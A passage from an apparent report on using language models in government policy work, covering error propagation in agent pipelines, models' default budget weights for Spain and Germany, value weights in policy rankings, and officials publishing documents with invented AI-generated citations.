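Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six arrangements of agents with three Qwen models. It was good at predicting where errors would do the most damage. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.84, where 1 means the same order, compared with 0.47 for a regression that linked the initial error directly to the final answer. REPA was much less accurate in predicting the size of the damage. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the regression's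 0.25 to 0.26. A ministry could use such a model to decide which step to check, but not to estimate how many of its briefings are wrong.

The experiments also found that an error in material all the agents received lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, partly because other agents could outvote or correct it in some arrangements. The material that later steps share is therefore the first place to check. In a policy pipeline, this is the problem definition and the extracted table.

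Adding evidence in the right place also saves money. Giving retrieved evidence to one agent that REPA selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no evidence and used 16% more tokens. Giving it to every agent used far more tokens, and accuracy was higher for two of the models but lower for the third. The main tests used questions about Wikipedia articles, so the estimates could be quite different for a pipeline that reads laws or evaluations.

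### Whether current models repair their own mistakes

The compounding formula assumes that errors are never corrected. In 2026, several groups tested this assumption on long tasks, and their results seem contradictory at first.

The most encouraging evidence on self-correction comes from *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,403 errors by agents that operate computers and websites. The agents repaired 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks without help, typically within two or three steps. Newer models did better. In desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they had repaired every error, but only 18.0% when they had repaired some and 20.6% when they had repaired none.

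Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, report much lower rates for stronger models. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of a set of long office-style tasks from a clean start. When the researchers restarted its failed runs from a point after its decisive mistake, it recovered in only 21.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 23.7%.

The two studies sampled different errors. Duan and colleagues counted every error, including those an agent sees at once, such as typing into the wrong box. Hu and colleagues started from failed runs, so their sample excluded any mistake that the model had fixed the first time. Together, the results suggest that models fix most errors that show on the screen but few that don't.

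Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern. After a first mistake, agents completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Programming agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered because the computer returned an error message or reported a failed test. *ASIWorld* (2026), which placed agents in a simulated survival game, also found that most eventually recovered from explicit errors but lost track of details when nothing prompted them.

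Nothing crashes when a table in a policy document has the wrong unemployment rate, so there is no prompt to look for the error. The closest evidence for this kind of work is *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), which tested whether 19 models could make a change to a document and then reverse it. For example, a model had to split a charity's accounts into one file per type of expense and then merge the files again. A perfect model would return the original every time. After 20 such edits, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

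Their results also show that the simple formula can be too pessimistic. GPT 5.4's documents were 94.3% intact after two edits. If every further pair of edits had done the same proportional damage, 56% would have been intact after 20 edits, but 71.5% was. The most fragile parts were probably damaged first. The models are unlikely to have repaired earlier damage, because each edit began in a new session with only the damaged document. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models kept it intact.

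Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies and probably make fewer mistakes. It's less clear whether they also catch more of the silent ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes conflicting evidence. A widely cited study found that models can't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, while some later papers found that they can under narrower conditions. In one comparison of older models that the survey describes, the weakest corrected 26.8% of its errors and the strongest 16.7%, perhaps because the errors the strongest still made were all hard to correct.

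In Hu and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT 5.5 that there was an error somewhere raised its recovery rate by 5.8 percentage points, while telling it where the error was raised the rate by 20.3. Without such help, none of the six models repaired a planning error at the first opportunity. Recovery fell to zero once the original mistake was no longer in the 20 most recent screenshots, which were all the models could see. In a pipeline where each agent receives only the previous agent's text, the evidence is no longer visible after one step.

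### Checks that a policy pipeline could use

These findings suggest a different check for each handover:

| Handover | Likely error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Question to search | Wrong definition or goal | An official approves a written definition and looks at a sample of what the search found |
| Document to table | Wrong figure, year or group | Each row keeps a quotation and page number. Software confirms that the figure is in the quotation, and a person or a different model confirms what it refers to |
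| Table to results | Wrong comparison or arithmetic | Ordinary code does the calculations from the table and keeps a link to the rows |
| Results to briefing | A claim or cause that the rows don't support | A reader with the table and sources traces each claim, and can send the draft back |

If a ministry can make only one of the last three checks, the best one is at the table. That is the last point where a figure still looks as it does in the source, and every later step uses it. In OPERA, this would mean checking the summaries against the reports before the classifiers label them.

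Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) provide some evidence in *AgentEval* for checking every step. They had GPT-4o grade the steps of three business pipelines, one of which processed documents. Grading every step, with a record of which steps depended on which, found 89% of the steps that experts had marked as failures. Grading only the final output found 41%. The comparison is biased towards the first method, since a grader that sees only the final output can hardly identify a fault in an earlier step. The more useful finding for a ministry is that 63% of the failing steps had inherited their fault from an earlier one, so fixing the source would have removed most of the failures.

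Keeping figures in a table instead of prose should prevent some errors from becoming hidden, but the evidence for this is thin. Singh and Pawar didn't test it. Barrak compared loose handovers with structured ones, and accuracy on code questions was as much as 36 points higher with structured ones when Claude Sonnet 4 played every role. But Claude's first answers in the structured version were already 96% correct, compared with 54% when it worked alone, so most of the gain came before any handover, perhaps from clearer instructions. On logic questions, structure raised accuracy by seven points at most.

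A final check is still worthwhile because the Writer can introduce its own errors. The checker needs to have the sources and be able to stop the draft, which Singh and Pawar's final check lacked. AVA's check of each sentence meets both requirements, so their result doesn't count against AVA's approach. Whoever returns a draft should also identify the wrong figure and supply the right one.

Asking a model to read the full record of a run and find the first mistake is less promising. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models this task, and the best succeeded in fewer than a third of runs. They also trained a small model for the task, which did better, but the training used thousands of labelled steps, and no ministry has that many for its own pipeline.

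A ministry can cheaply copy the method of the Snowball experiment. It could alter 50 figures in a copy of its own table, swap some years and target groups, run the remaining steps, and count how many of the changes reach the briefing. Because staff planted the errors, they would have the reference answers that policy work normally lacks. The result would apply to that ministry's documents and models, and staff could repeat the test whenever either changed. The test wouldn't reveal evidence that the search had missed, so someone who knows the field would still have to look for gaps.

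## Language models dividing a social budget for Spain and Germany

Any ranking of policies gives some goals more weight than others, whether or not anyone chose the weights. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) had four commercial language models divide a national social budget to find the weights the models apply by default.

### Forty-eight budgets

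The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, all of which now have successors. In April 2026, each received the instruction "You are a public policy expert", a total budget, and a list of 12 areas divided into 72 budget lines. Each model had to give every line a percentage and a short reason, with the percentages adding up to 100.

The Spanish prompt set a budget of \$390 billion and listed the country's problems, including youth unemployment of about 28%, a housing crisis, an ageing population and underfunded long-term care. The German prompt set \$1.2 trillion and mentioned ageing, more than two million refugees, the energy transition, housing shortages in large cities and the gap between east and west. Each model answered six times per country.

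The models differed most visibly on pensions and services for older people:

| Average share for pensions | Spain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 25.6% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek | 16.4% | 13.7% |
| Grok (calculated from the averages) | about 11% | about 15% |
| GPT-4o | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Average of the four | 15.3% | 14.1% |
| Real spending, approximate | 40–45% | 40–45% |

Claude put almost half of the Spanish budget into pensions and health, while GPT-4o spread the money much more evenly. The developer's home country was a poor predictor of which models would produce similar budgets. Claude (American) and DeepSeek (Chinese) produced the most similar ones, with a correlation of 0.99 for Spain, compared with 0.80 between Claude and GPT-4o (also American).

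Claude also changed its budget most between countries. It gave the largest share to pensions in Spain and to health in Germany (25.7%). GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced nearly the same budget for both countries, although the prompts described different problems. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that only Claude responded substantially to the national context, but Grok's pension share seems to have been almost four percentage points higher for Germany than for Spain, and its migration share was 4.8% for Germany and 3.4% for Spain.

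A single answer can mislead, because the models sometimes gave very different budgets when the question was repeated. Claude's six Spanish budgets all gave pensions between 24% and 26%, but its German budgets gave them anywhere from 15% to 26%. DeepSeek's share for Spanish health care ranged from 7% to 24%, or from \$27 billion to \$94 billion. An official who asked once would have seen only one of these figures, with a plausible reason for it.

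The paper's statistical tests exaggerate how certain the differences between models are. With six budgets per model, the statistic it uses to compare two models can't exceed 36, yet the paper reports values as high as 628. The researchers probably counted budget lines as separate observations. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o on Spanish pensions is large enough to be convincing without a test, but smaller gaps may be due to chance.

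### How far the budgets are from real spending

According to Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, the models gave pensions about a third of their real share, housing four times its real share and employment twice. Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself. The real figures cover only social spending, such as pensions, health and family benefits, while the models also had to fund education, the environment, justice and four other areas, which took about 40% of the money. A model could therefore divide the rest in the same proportions as real spending and still appear to underfund pensions.

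A fairer comparison uses only the five areas that appear in both the models' figures and the real ones, and rescales each set to total 100%. The models' figures here are the published averages, using Spain's where the countries differ. The real figures are the midpoints of the published ranges.

| Area | Models, whole budget | Real, all social spending | Models, five areas | Real, five areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
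| Pensions | 15.3% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 2% |

The shortfalls for health and family disappear. Pensions still get only about half their real share, and the excess for housing and employment grows.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models mirror public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. That may be right, but the Spanish prompt named both problems, and the German one named housing. The number of budget lines in each area could also have influenced the answers. Housing had seven of the 72 lines and pensions had five, so a model that split the money evenly across the lines would give housing 9.7% and pensions 6.9%. GPT-4o gave pensions a similar share, 8%. Researchers could separate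 these explanations by removing the problems from the prompts and changing the number of lines in each area.

No model regularly gave more than 1% of the budget to lines such as the care of unaccompanied minors. The same caution applies to this finding, because the average line got only 1.4% and the paper doesn't compare these small lines with real spending.

A model's budget isn't necessarily wrong because it differs from real spending. Most pension money goes to people who have already earned a legal right to it, so existing budgets reflect decades of promises. Someone designing a welfare state from scratch might well spend more on housing. But GPT-4o's budget would be useless to a finance minister who has to pay next month's pensions.

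### Whether a budget reveals a model's values

These budgets show how particular versions of the models responded to one prompt. They may not reflect the models' political views, since other experiments suggest that a different task could change the answer considerably.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models. They asked the same questions both alone and as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The models' preferences stayed in broadly the same order, but the rate at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A model that treats one outcome as worth two of another in one task might treat it as worth about five in the next. Rewording the question had a much smaller effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable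 model in the test, was also the most sensitive to the task when ranking countries.

A model's political answers can also depend on the language used. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that four of five models gave more left-leaning economic answers in Spanish than in English on a reworded political questionnaire, but only one did with the official wording. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values in models' short answers and those in their long ones, so a multiple-choice test may be a poor guide to the values in a ten-page briefing.

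A ministry therefore can't assume that the values a model showed in a published test apply to its own system. But it can test whether its own prompt repeatedly produces the same tilt. Such a tilt matters because users may adopt it. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a budget among four government sectors before and after talking to a politically biased model. Their budgets moved towards the model's bias, even when it conflicted with their own politics.

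### Why facts alone don't produce a ranking

Suppose the labour ministry has scored its three options from 0 to 10 on effect, low cost and fairness, and everyone accepts the scores.

| Option | Effect | Low cost | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 9 |

To rank the options, the ministry has to combine the three columns. The usual way is a weighted sum,

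$$S_i = \sum_j w_j\, s_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is option $i$'s score on criterion $j$, $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. Option A's total with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 is 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.6.

| Weights (effect, low cost, fairness) | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | **6.6** | 5.6 | 6.1 | A |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 4.1 | **7.1** | 5.6 | B |
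| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 4.6 | 5.6 | **7.6** | C |

Any of the three options can rank first on the same facts, depending on the weights. Better evidence, such as a higher-rated study or a more accurate simulator, can correct the scores but can't determine the weights. Choosing equal weights, which puts C first with 6.7, is also a value judgment that fairness matters exactly as much as effect.

The ministry can still rule out some options on the facts alone. An option D with scores of 5, 2 and 3 would lose to A under any weights, because it is worse on all three criteria. The ministry can also calculate how much the choice depends on the weights. A comes first only when effect gets more than about 64% of the weight, if cost and fairness split the rest equally. A minister may find it easier to say whether effect matters that much than to pick three exact weights.

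The choice of goal for a simulator also affects how much weight each outcome gets. When Mi and colleagues set the goal as the size of the pension fund instead of GDP or welfare, the planner raised the average contribution rate from 9.4% to 17.5%. The fund ended 87% larger and GDP 2.5% smaller than under direct advice.

The scores can also lean in one direction. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, asked 20 models to predict the direction of effects reported in leading economics and finance journals. They focused on cases where supporters of government intervention and of free markets would expect different results, such as the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. Seventeen models were more accurate when the published result fitted the pro-intervention view. The average gap was 10.5 percentage points, and it was largest in health care. Claude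 Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 leaned slightly the other way.

Part of this gap may come from sensible guessing, since a model that picks the more common answer when it is unsure will do better on the more common kind of case. About 58% of the published results fitted the pro-intervention view, as did about 60% of the models' predictions. The "effect" column an official sees will still contain more mistakes about policies whose results favour the market view.

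### A first draft for people to revise

One way to handle the weights is to let a model fill in the scores and have people debate the result. Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) did this for 13 local climate policies, such as green roofs and congestion charges, in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*. GPT-4 scored each policy from 1 to 10 on 11 criteria. TOPSIS, a standard method, then ranked the policies by how close each was to an imaginary policy with the best score on every criterion and how far it was from one with the worst scores.

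The ranking of climate policies gave equal weight to 11 criteria. Nine concerned quality of life, such as convenience and the look of a neighbourhood, and only two concerned climate change (cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate). Climate change therefore made up about 18% of the total weight. With all 11 criteria, redesigning streets for all users ranked first and electrifying municipal vehicles seventh. With only the two climate criteria, nature-based projects such as wetlands ranked first and electric vehicles second.

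Bina and colleagues compared GPT-4's ranking with one based on scores from members of their own research group, mostly students, and found "rough agreement". The same four policies topped both rankings. Among the other seven that both had ranked, the rank correlation was exactly zero, so there was no overall agreement on their order. Programmes that rescue surplus food came fifth out of 11 in the human ranking and tenth in GPT-4's. The students weren't experts, so this doesn't show which ranking was better, but GPT-4's draft was a more reliable guide to the top policies than to the others.

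The researchers intended the table as a draft for people to keep revising, and GPT-4's written reasons make that easier. It gave a ban on petrol leaf blowers 6 out of 10 for helping a town adapt to climate change, though its explanation described the link as indirect. A resident who reads this can propose a 2 and see whether the ranking changes. But a busy council might adopt the draft unrevised, including the equal weights.

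### Letting policymakers set the balance

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, make the weights a setting that the user must choose. They applied their method to three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested measures against each harm, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. The software searches for the set of measures with the highest value of

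$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D.$$

$M$ is the reduction in harm. To estimate it, a language model rewrites a short story about the harm as if the measures were in force, and another model rates how severe and widespread the harm is in each version. $C$ is the total cost of the measures, as judged by experts, and $D$ is the average public support for the measures. The user sets $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

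| Weights (harm, cost, public) | Average number of measures | Fall in severity on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 |

Going from one measure to 11 adds only about half a point. When cost had no weight, 67% of the runs chose at least one measure that an expert had judged legally or technically impossible. Barnett and colleagues recommend excluding such measures from the start instead of treating them as expensive.

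Some value choices remain hidden in the formula. It adds up costs but averages public support, so each extra measure makes a set more expensive without necessarily making it more popular. This favours short lists, whether or not the user prefers them. The researchers also chose to weight severity at 65% of the harm score and the number of people affected at 35%.

The harm scores measure how serious a story seems, not what a law would achieve. They are uncertain even as measures of seriousness, because the original human raters hardly agreed with each other. The model's severity ratings did match the average human rating fairly well on 18 test stories, with a correlation of 0.79. The four researchers acted as the "experts", and no policymaker has tried the method. Still, someone who disagrees with the result can change a weight and run the method again, which isn't possible with a chatbot's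 recommendation.

### Homelessness: a model compared with local experts

If weights differ between people, a model can disagree with one expert without being wrong. Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, allowed for this by measuring how much experts disagreed with each other. They worked with specialists to write one dilemma about homelessness in Barcelona, then had GPT-4.1 generate the rest for Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau. Each dilemma offered four policies. For every city except Macau, two local experts and GPT-4.1 each ranked the policies in ten local dilemmas.

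| Same first choice | GPT-4.1 and the experts, on average | The two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% |

Random choices would match 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at least about as often as the experts agreed with each other. These figures are imprecise because each city had only ten dilemmas. The 20% for South Bend, for example, means that the experts agreed on two.

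GPT-4.1 tended to choose policies that protected people from immediate physical danger, while the experts more often chose training, peer support and ways for homeless people to take part in decisions. For people living in their cars in South Bend, GPT-4.1 chose a supervised car park, and the expert chose grants to convert buildings into stable housing. The two choices reflect different priorities between immediate safety and longer-term housing, not a factual error in either.

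For Barcelona, Le Coz and colleagues also ran both sets of choices through a simulation of homeless people's lives, using three dilemmas on which GPT-4.1 and the expert had disagreed. GPT-4.1's policies met the simulated people's needs slightly better overall, though the results were almost identical in one dilemma. The simulation relied on another model, DeepSeek-R1, to set how each policy would change people's behaviour, and it covered only two months, which puts policies with slower benefits at a disadvantage.

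Choosing between policies is also easier than deciding which household gets help. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested models on real data about people seeking homelessness services. The models' rankings poorly matched both official vulnerability scores and the help that caseworkers had arranged.

### Estimating public opinion in 125 countries

A government could try to base its weights on what the public wants, and where no survey exists it might ask a model to estimate this. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested four models on a closely related task. A survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries had asked whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and what share of people in their country they thought would. The models had to predict each country's average answer to the second question.

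Given full information about a country, including its real answer to the first question, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 5.1 percentage points on average. This was only slightly better than giving the worldwide average of 41.3% for every country, which would have been off by 5.4 points. A simple regression using just the first answer was off by 4.0 points.

The first answer was also the only information that helped. Without it, the correlation between predictions and reality was close to zero for all four models, even when the prompt included income, inequality, education, religion and temperature. Some models still had a fairly low average error because their guesses were near the world average, even though they couldn't tell countries apart.

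Powdthavee and Geiger then tested Claude Haiku 4.5 without the survey data. The model first estimated what share of people in each country would give 1% of their income, and its estimates were wrong by an average of 35 points. When it used those estimates to answer the second question, its error doubled from 8.5 to 17.4 points, and its predictions no longer had any relation to the real differences between countries.

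A model's estimate for a poorly documented country may therefore contain almost no information about it, however specific it sounds. A ministry in Guinea, where 84% of people said they would contribute, could get much the same answer as one in France, where 51% did. Describing the country in more detail may not help, just as it barely changed GPT-4o's budget. A small local survey would be more useful. The models in this study were mostly small and the prompts were all in English, so stronger models may do better. A ministry should still check that they are more accurate than a single fixed guess before using them.

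This also limits what a model can contribute to a method like that of Barnett and colleagues. They oppose using simulated public opinion as the starting data, and the 125-country results support their position.

### Human advisers have values too

A defender of these systems can reply that no adviser is neutral. The experts in South Bend mostly disagreed with each other, and a minister who hires an economist from a trade union or a bank also gets the economist's priorities. Fourie and colleagues add that officials can use models to question human interpretations and so reveal people's biases.

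Models are also easier to test than human advisers. An adviser asked to divide the same budget 48 times would remember the earlier answers. A ministry can run this test on a model in an afternoon, changing the order of the areas, the language or the governing party's name, and publish the results. Lee and colleagues could measure a lean across hundreds of economic questions, and few human advisers would agree to answer that many.

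The reply is weaker where many offices use the same model, because they will tend to get the same bias, whereas advisers with different biases may correct one another. People also usually know if an adviser comes from a union or a bank, but they can't see a model's bias until somebody tests for it.

Test results can also stop being valid when a supplier replaces the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku in February 2026, so Powdthavee and Geiger had to use its successor for their last experiment. Even when given the real survey answer, the newer model made larger errors on average, although it was better at telling countries apart.

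## Official documents with invented sources, and what checking by officials can catch

Nesta, the World Bank and the OECD all rely partly on users to check what their tools produce. Yet several governments have recently published documents without anyone checking whether the cited sources existed.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies started work on a national AI policy in 2024. The draft went through many versions before Cabinet approved it for public comment, and the department published it on 10 April 2026. The minister, Solly Malatsi, says he also examined it closely. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) quotes him as saying that his side was "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards.

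People outside government found the fault. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, an organisation called Article One wrote to Malatsi about problems with the draft on 24 April. The next day, the news site News24 reported that some of the sources in the draft were fictitious. At least six of the draft's 67 references did not exist.

The department first called these "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance, according to The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's credibility. AI use was still an inference, and Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy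 due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes him as calling unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation".

The department told a parliamentary hearing on 26 May that it had suspended two officials, who had acknowledged that ChatGPT was used to edit the document. Nobody had disclosed this during drafting. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, traced the references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background, but when the committee asked whether the fake references had come from it, she would not confirm that. At the time of the hearing, the department had not established whether ChatGPT invented the references or somebody copied them from the translation.

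Either way, a search for the titles would have exposed the invented sources. iAfrica reports that Malatsi told Parliament his department learnt of the problem from the media. Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026) takes its title from his later explanation.

Even a small check would probably have worked. If a reviewer picks $k$ of the 67 references at random and looks each one up, and six are fake, the chance of finding at least one fake is

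$$P = 1 - \binom{61}{k} \Big/ \binom{67}{k}.$$

That gives 38% for five references, 64% for ten and 89% for 20. Finding one fake is enough reason to check the rest. Looking up all 67 would take just over an hour at a minute each.

The omission has delayed South Africa's AI policy by most of a year. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports that Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June. Seven unpaid outside experts are to assess the evidence and references while the department rewrites the text. As of September, Malatsi was aiming to put a new draft before Cabinet by the end of March 2027.

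### Other reports and rulings

Commissioned reports have also contained invented sources. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department accepted and published it. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, later noticed references to works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that a GPT-4o system had helped to produce the report, and repaid the final instalment of a contract worth about A\$440,000.

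In the United States, a commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, published a report on children's health in May 2025. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the report's sources did not exist. The White House blamed formatting, and the government corrected the report without withdrawing it. Officials didn't admit to using AI, but the *Washington Post* found that some links in the report contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds.

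All three governments said at some point that the substance of the document was unaffected. That can be true, since a claim may have other, genuine sources, but it can also mean that the references never supported the argument. To find out which, somebody has to check what support remains for each claim that cited a fake source.

Two South African rulings with faulty citations fared differently in court. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, describes an acting judge's decision in a dispute between two parents over where their children should go to school. The decision contained at least 11 fictitious or incorrect citations, but the appeal judges found that he had reached the right result. Broughton also reports that a labour commissioner relied on a nonexistent judgment when he let six former Post Office employees pursue unfair dismissal claims. The court declared his ruling a nullity because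 the law protected the insolvent Post Office from such proceedings. In both cases, the court inferred from the errors that AI had been used.

Courts can find these errors more easily because the losing side has a strong reason to look up every citation. *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts* (Moyo, 2026) reports that three municipal employees facing dismissal got their disciplinary hearing halted over authorities that the chairperson may have taken from an AI tool. A policy briefing usually has no opponent with a similar reason to check its sources. Journalists and academics could catch the fake references in these reports only because governments had published the reports, so similar errors in internal briefings would probably stay hidden.

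### AI-drafted bills in the US House

Officials sometimes find the errors, but correcting them takes up the time that AI was supposed to save. Lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel turn proposals from members of Congress into bills. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (August 2026) reported that these lawyers were struggling with AI-generated proposals, many of them full of errors. The report is based on interviews with eight current and former officials who have dealt with the office.

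The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports that AI tools confuse tax credits, deductions, exclusions and grants, each of which distributes money differently, and cite the wrong sections of existing law. A bill that defines "state" as the 50 states can shut Washington, DC, and tribal nations out of a programme. This definition looks normal, so only an experienced drafter is likely to catch it. Of the House office's 78 attorneys, 58% have less than ten years' service.

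One person who has advised the office said that fixing an AI-drafted bill takes longer than writing it from scratch. Suppose a chatbot saves a congressional aide half a day, but a lawyer then needs two days for the bill instead of one. The aide's office will count this as a gain, although Congress as a whole has lost half a day. The AVA study would also miss such a loss, because it asked users how many hours they had saved but didn't count the time others later spent checking their work.

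The evidence for a surge in AI bills is weaker than the headlines suggest. Politico cited a 72% rise in requests to the office, but that figure covers only the first 60 days of the current Congress.

| Requests to the office | Previous Congress | Current Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| First 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +6% |
| The months after the first 60 days | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |

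The last row, calculated from the other two, shows that requests fell after the early surge. If AI has added to the lawyers' work, it is probably because each draft takes longer to fix. The evidence for even that comes from interviews, since nobody has published timings. In March the head of the office, Warren Burke, forecast more work, writing that it was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". He also wrote that text from outside often takes much longer to review, whether a person or a computer produced it. Politico found no case in which either chamber had voted on a bill written entirely by AI.

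The office also has its own checking tool, which shows exactly how a bill would change existing law. When the tool can't place a change with confidence, it returns an error, much as AVA declines to answer. But it can't check whether a member of Congress meant to offer a tax credit or a grant.

### How officials treat advice from a machine

In these incidents, people let errors through or spent a lot of time removing them. Experiments can show more precisely how people treat a machine's advice, and researchers have studied two risks. Automation bias is relying on advice because it comes from a machine, even when other evidence contradicts it. Selective adherence is accepting advice when it fits what a person already believes, such as a stereotype.

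Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three Dutch experiments to test whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, and whether they are more likely to follow advice that matches a stereotype about a group. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or an expert. Neither the first experiment, with 605 participants, nor the second, with 904, found any sign that people deferred more to the algorithm. In the second, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

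The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. They didn't defer more to the algorithm than to a human expert either, and stereotypes had no detectable effect on them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more careful. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because they relied on a discriminatory algorithm. This is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. People who show no automation bias in this sense may still miss errors, because they may trust algorithms and human experts equally but too much.

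Police officers did show a form of selective adherence. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch officers using a mock crime-prediction system trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition. Officers may therefore reject bad recommendations from a faulty system, but they may also reject good ones that would have corrected their own mistakes. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to officers' trust, so the reasons Policy Atlas shows for each label may not, on their own, change how carefully users check it.

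*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews earlier research and reaches a gloomier conclusion: an algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people are typically wrong about when to depart from it. Police have followed incorrect advice even when their job was to oversee the algorithm. American judges often overrule algorithms, but usually make the outcome worse. A high rate of overruling therefore doesn't show that oversight works, and a ministry would need to know how often the reviewer was right.

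Training may help people judge AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public responded to advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers less often in every version of the experiment. The paper suggests that their training may have made them better judges of AI, though it did not test this. Changing answers less often helps only when the advice is wrong. The paper also cites research in which the best remedy was to make users verify the output independently.

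All these experiments concern single predictions or recommendations, and the participants knew where the advice came from. There is much less experimental evidence on civil servants who receive a long briefing from a language model. Briefings may be harder to judge because they come with arguments and references, and a reviewer may not know that a model wrote them, as in South Africa, where the drafters had not told anyone.

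Interviews with politicians suggest that such silence is common. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Policymakers' Adoption of AI* (Crowley, Wright and colleagues, 2026) asked 45 US state legislators whether they used AI in their legislative work. Eight said yes, 21 said no and 16 preferred not to answer. The paper gives the share who said yes as 21%, but eight out of 45 is 18%. Even if everyone who answered did so honestly, the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 53%, depending on how many of the other 16 used AI. The interviews ran from August 2024 to July 2025, and the share is probably higher now.

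The legislators described AI as a research aid whose output needs human judgment, but nobody observed whether they checked it. Crowley and colleagues also built a chatbot that answers questions from a database of evaluated social programmes, and they classified what its users asked. Users explicitly requested highly rated programmes in about 20% of queries and asked about the studies behind a rating, such as the number of randomised trials, in 5%. These users included members of the public as well as officials, but the results still suggest that most people who see a rating will accept it without checking the evidence, which makes the accuracy of tools like Policy Atlas more important.

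### Four checks

Suppose the labour ministry receives a briefing that recommends a wage subsidy for young people and cites 40 references. "Checking the evidence" could mean any of four tasks. The times below are rough estimates.

| Check | What the official does | Time and skill |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Looks up its title, authors and publisher | About a minute each, so under an hour for all 40. Anyone can do it |
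| Does it support the claim? | Opens the cited page and compares the figure, year, group and wording | Five to ten minutes each, so six to 12 claims in an hour. Technical studies may need a specialist |
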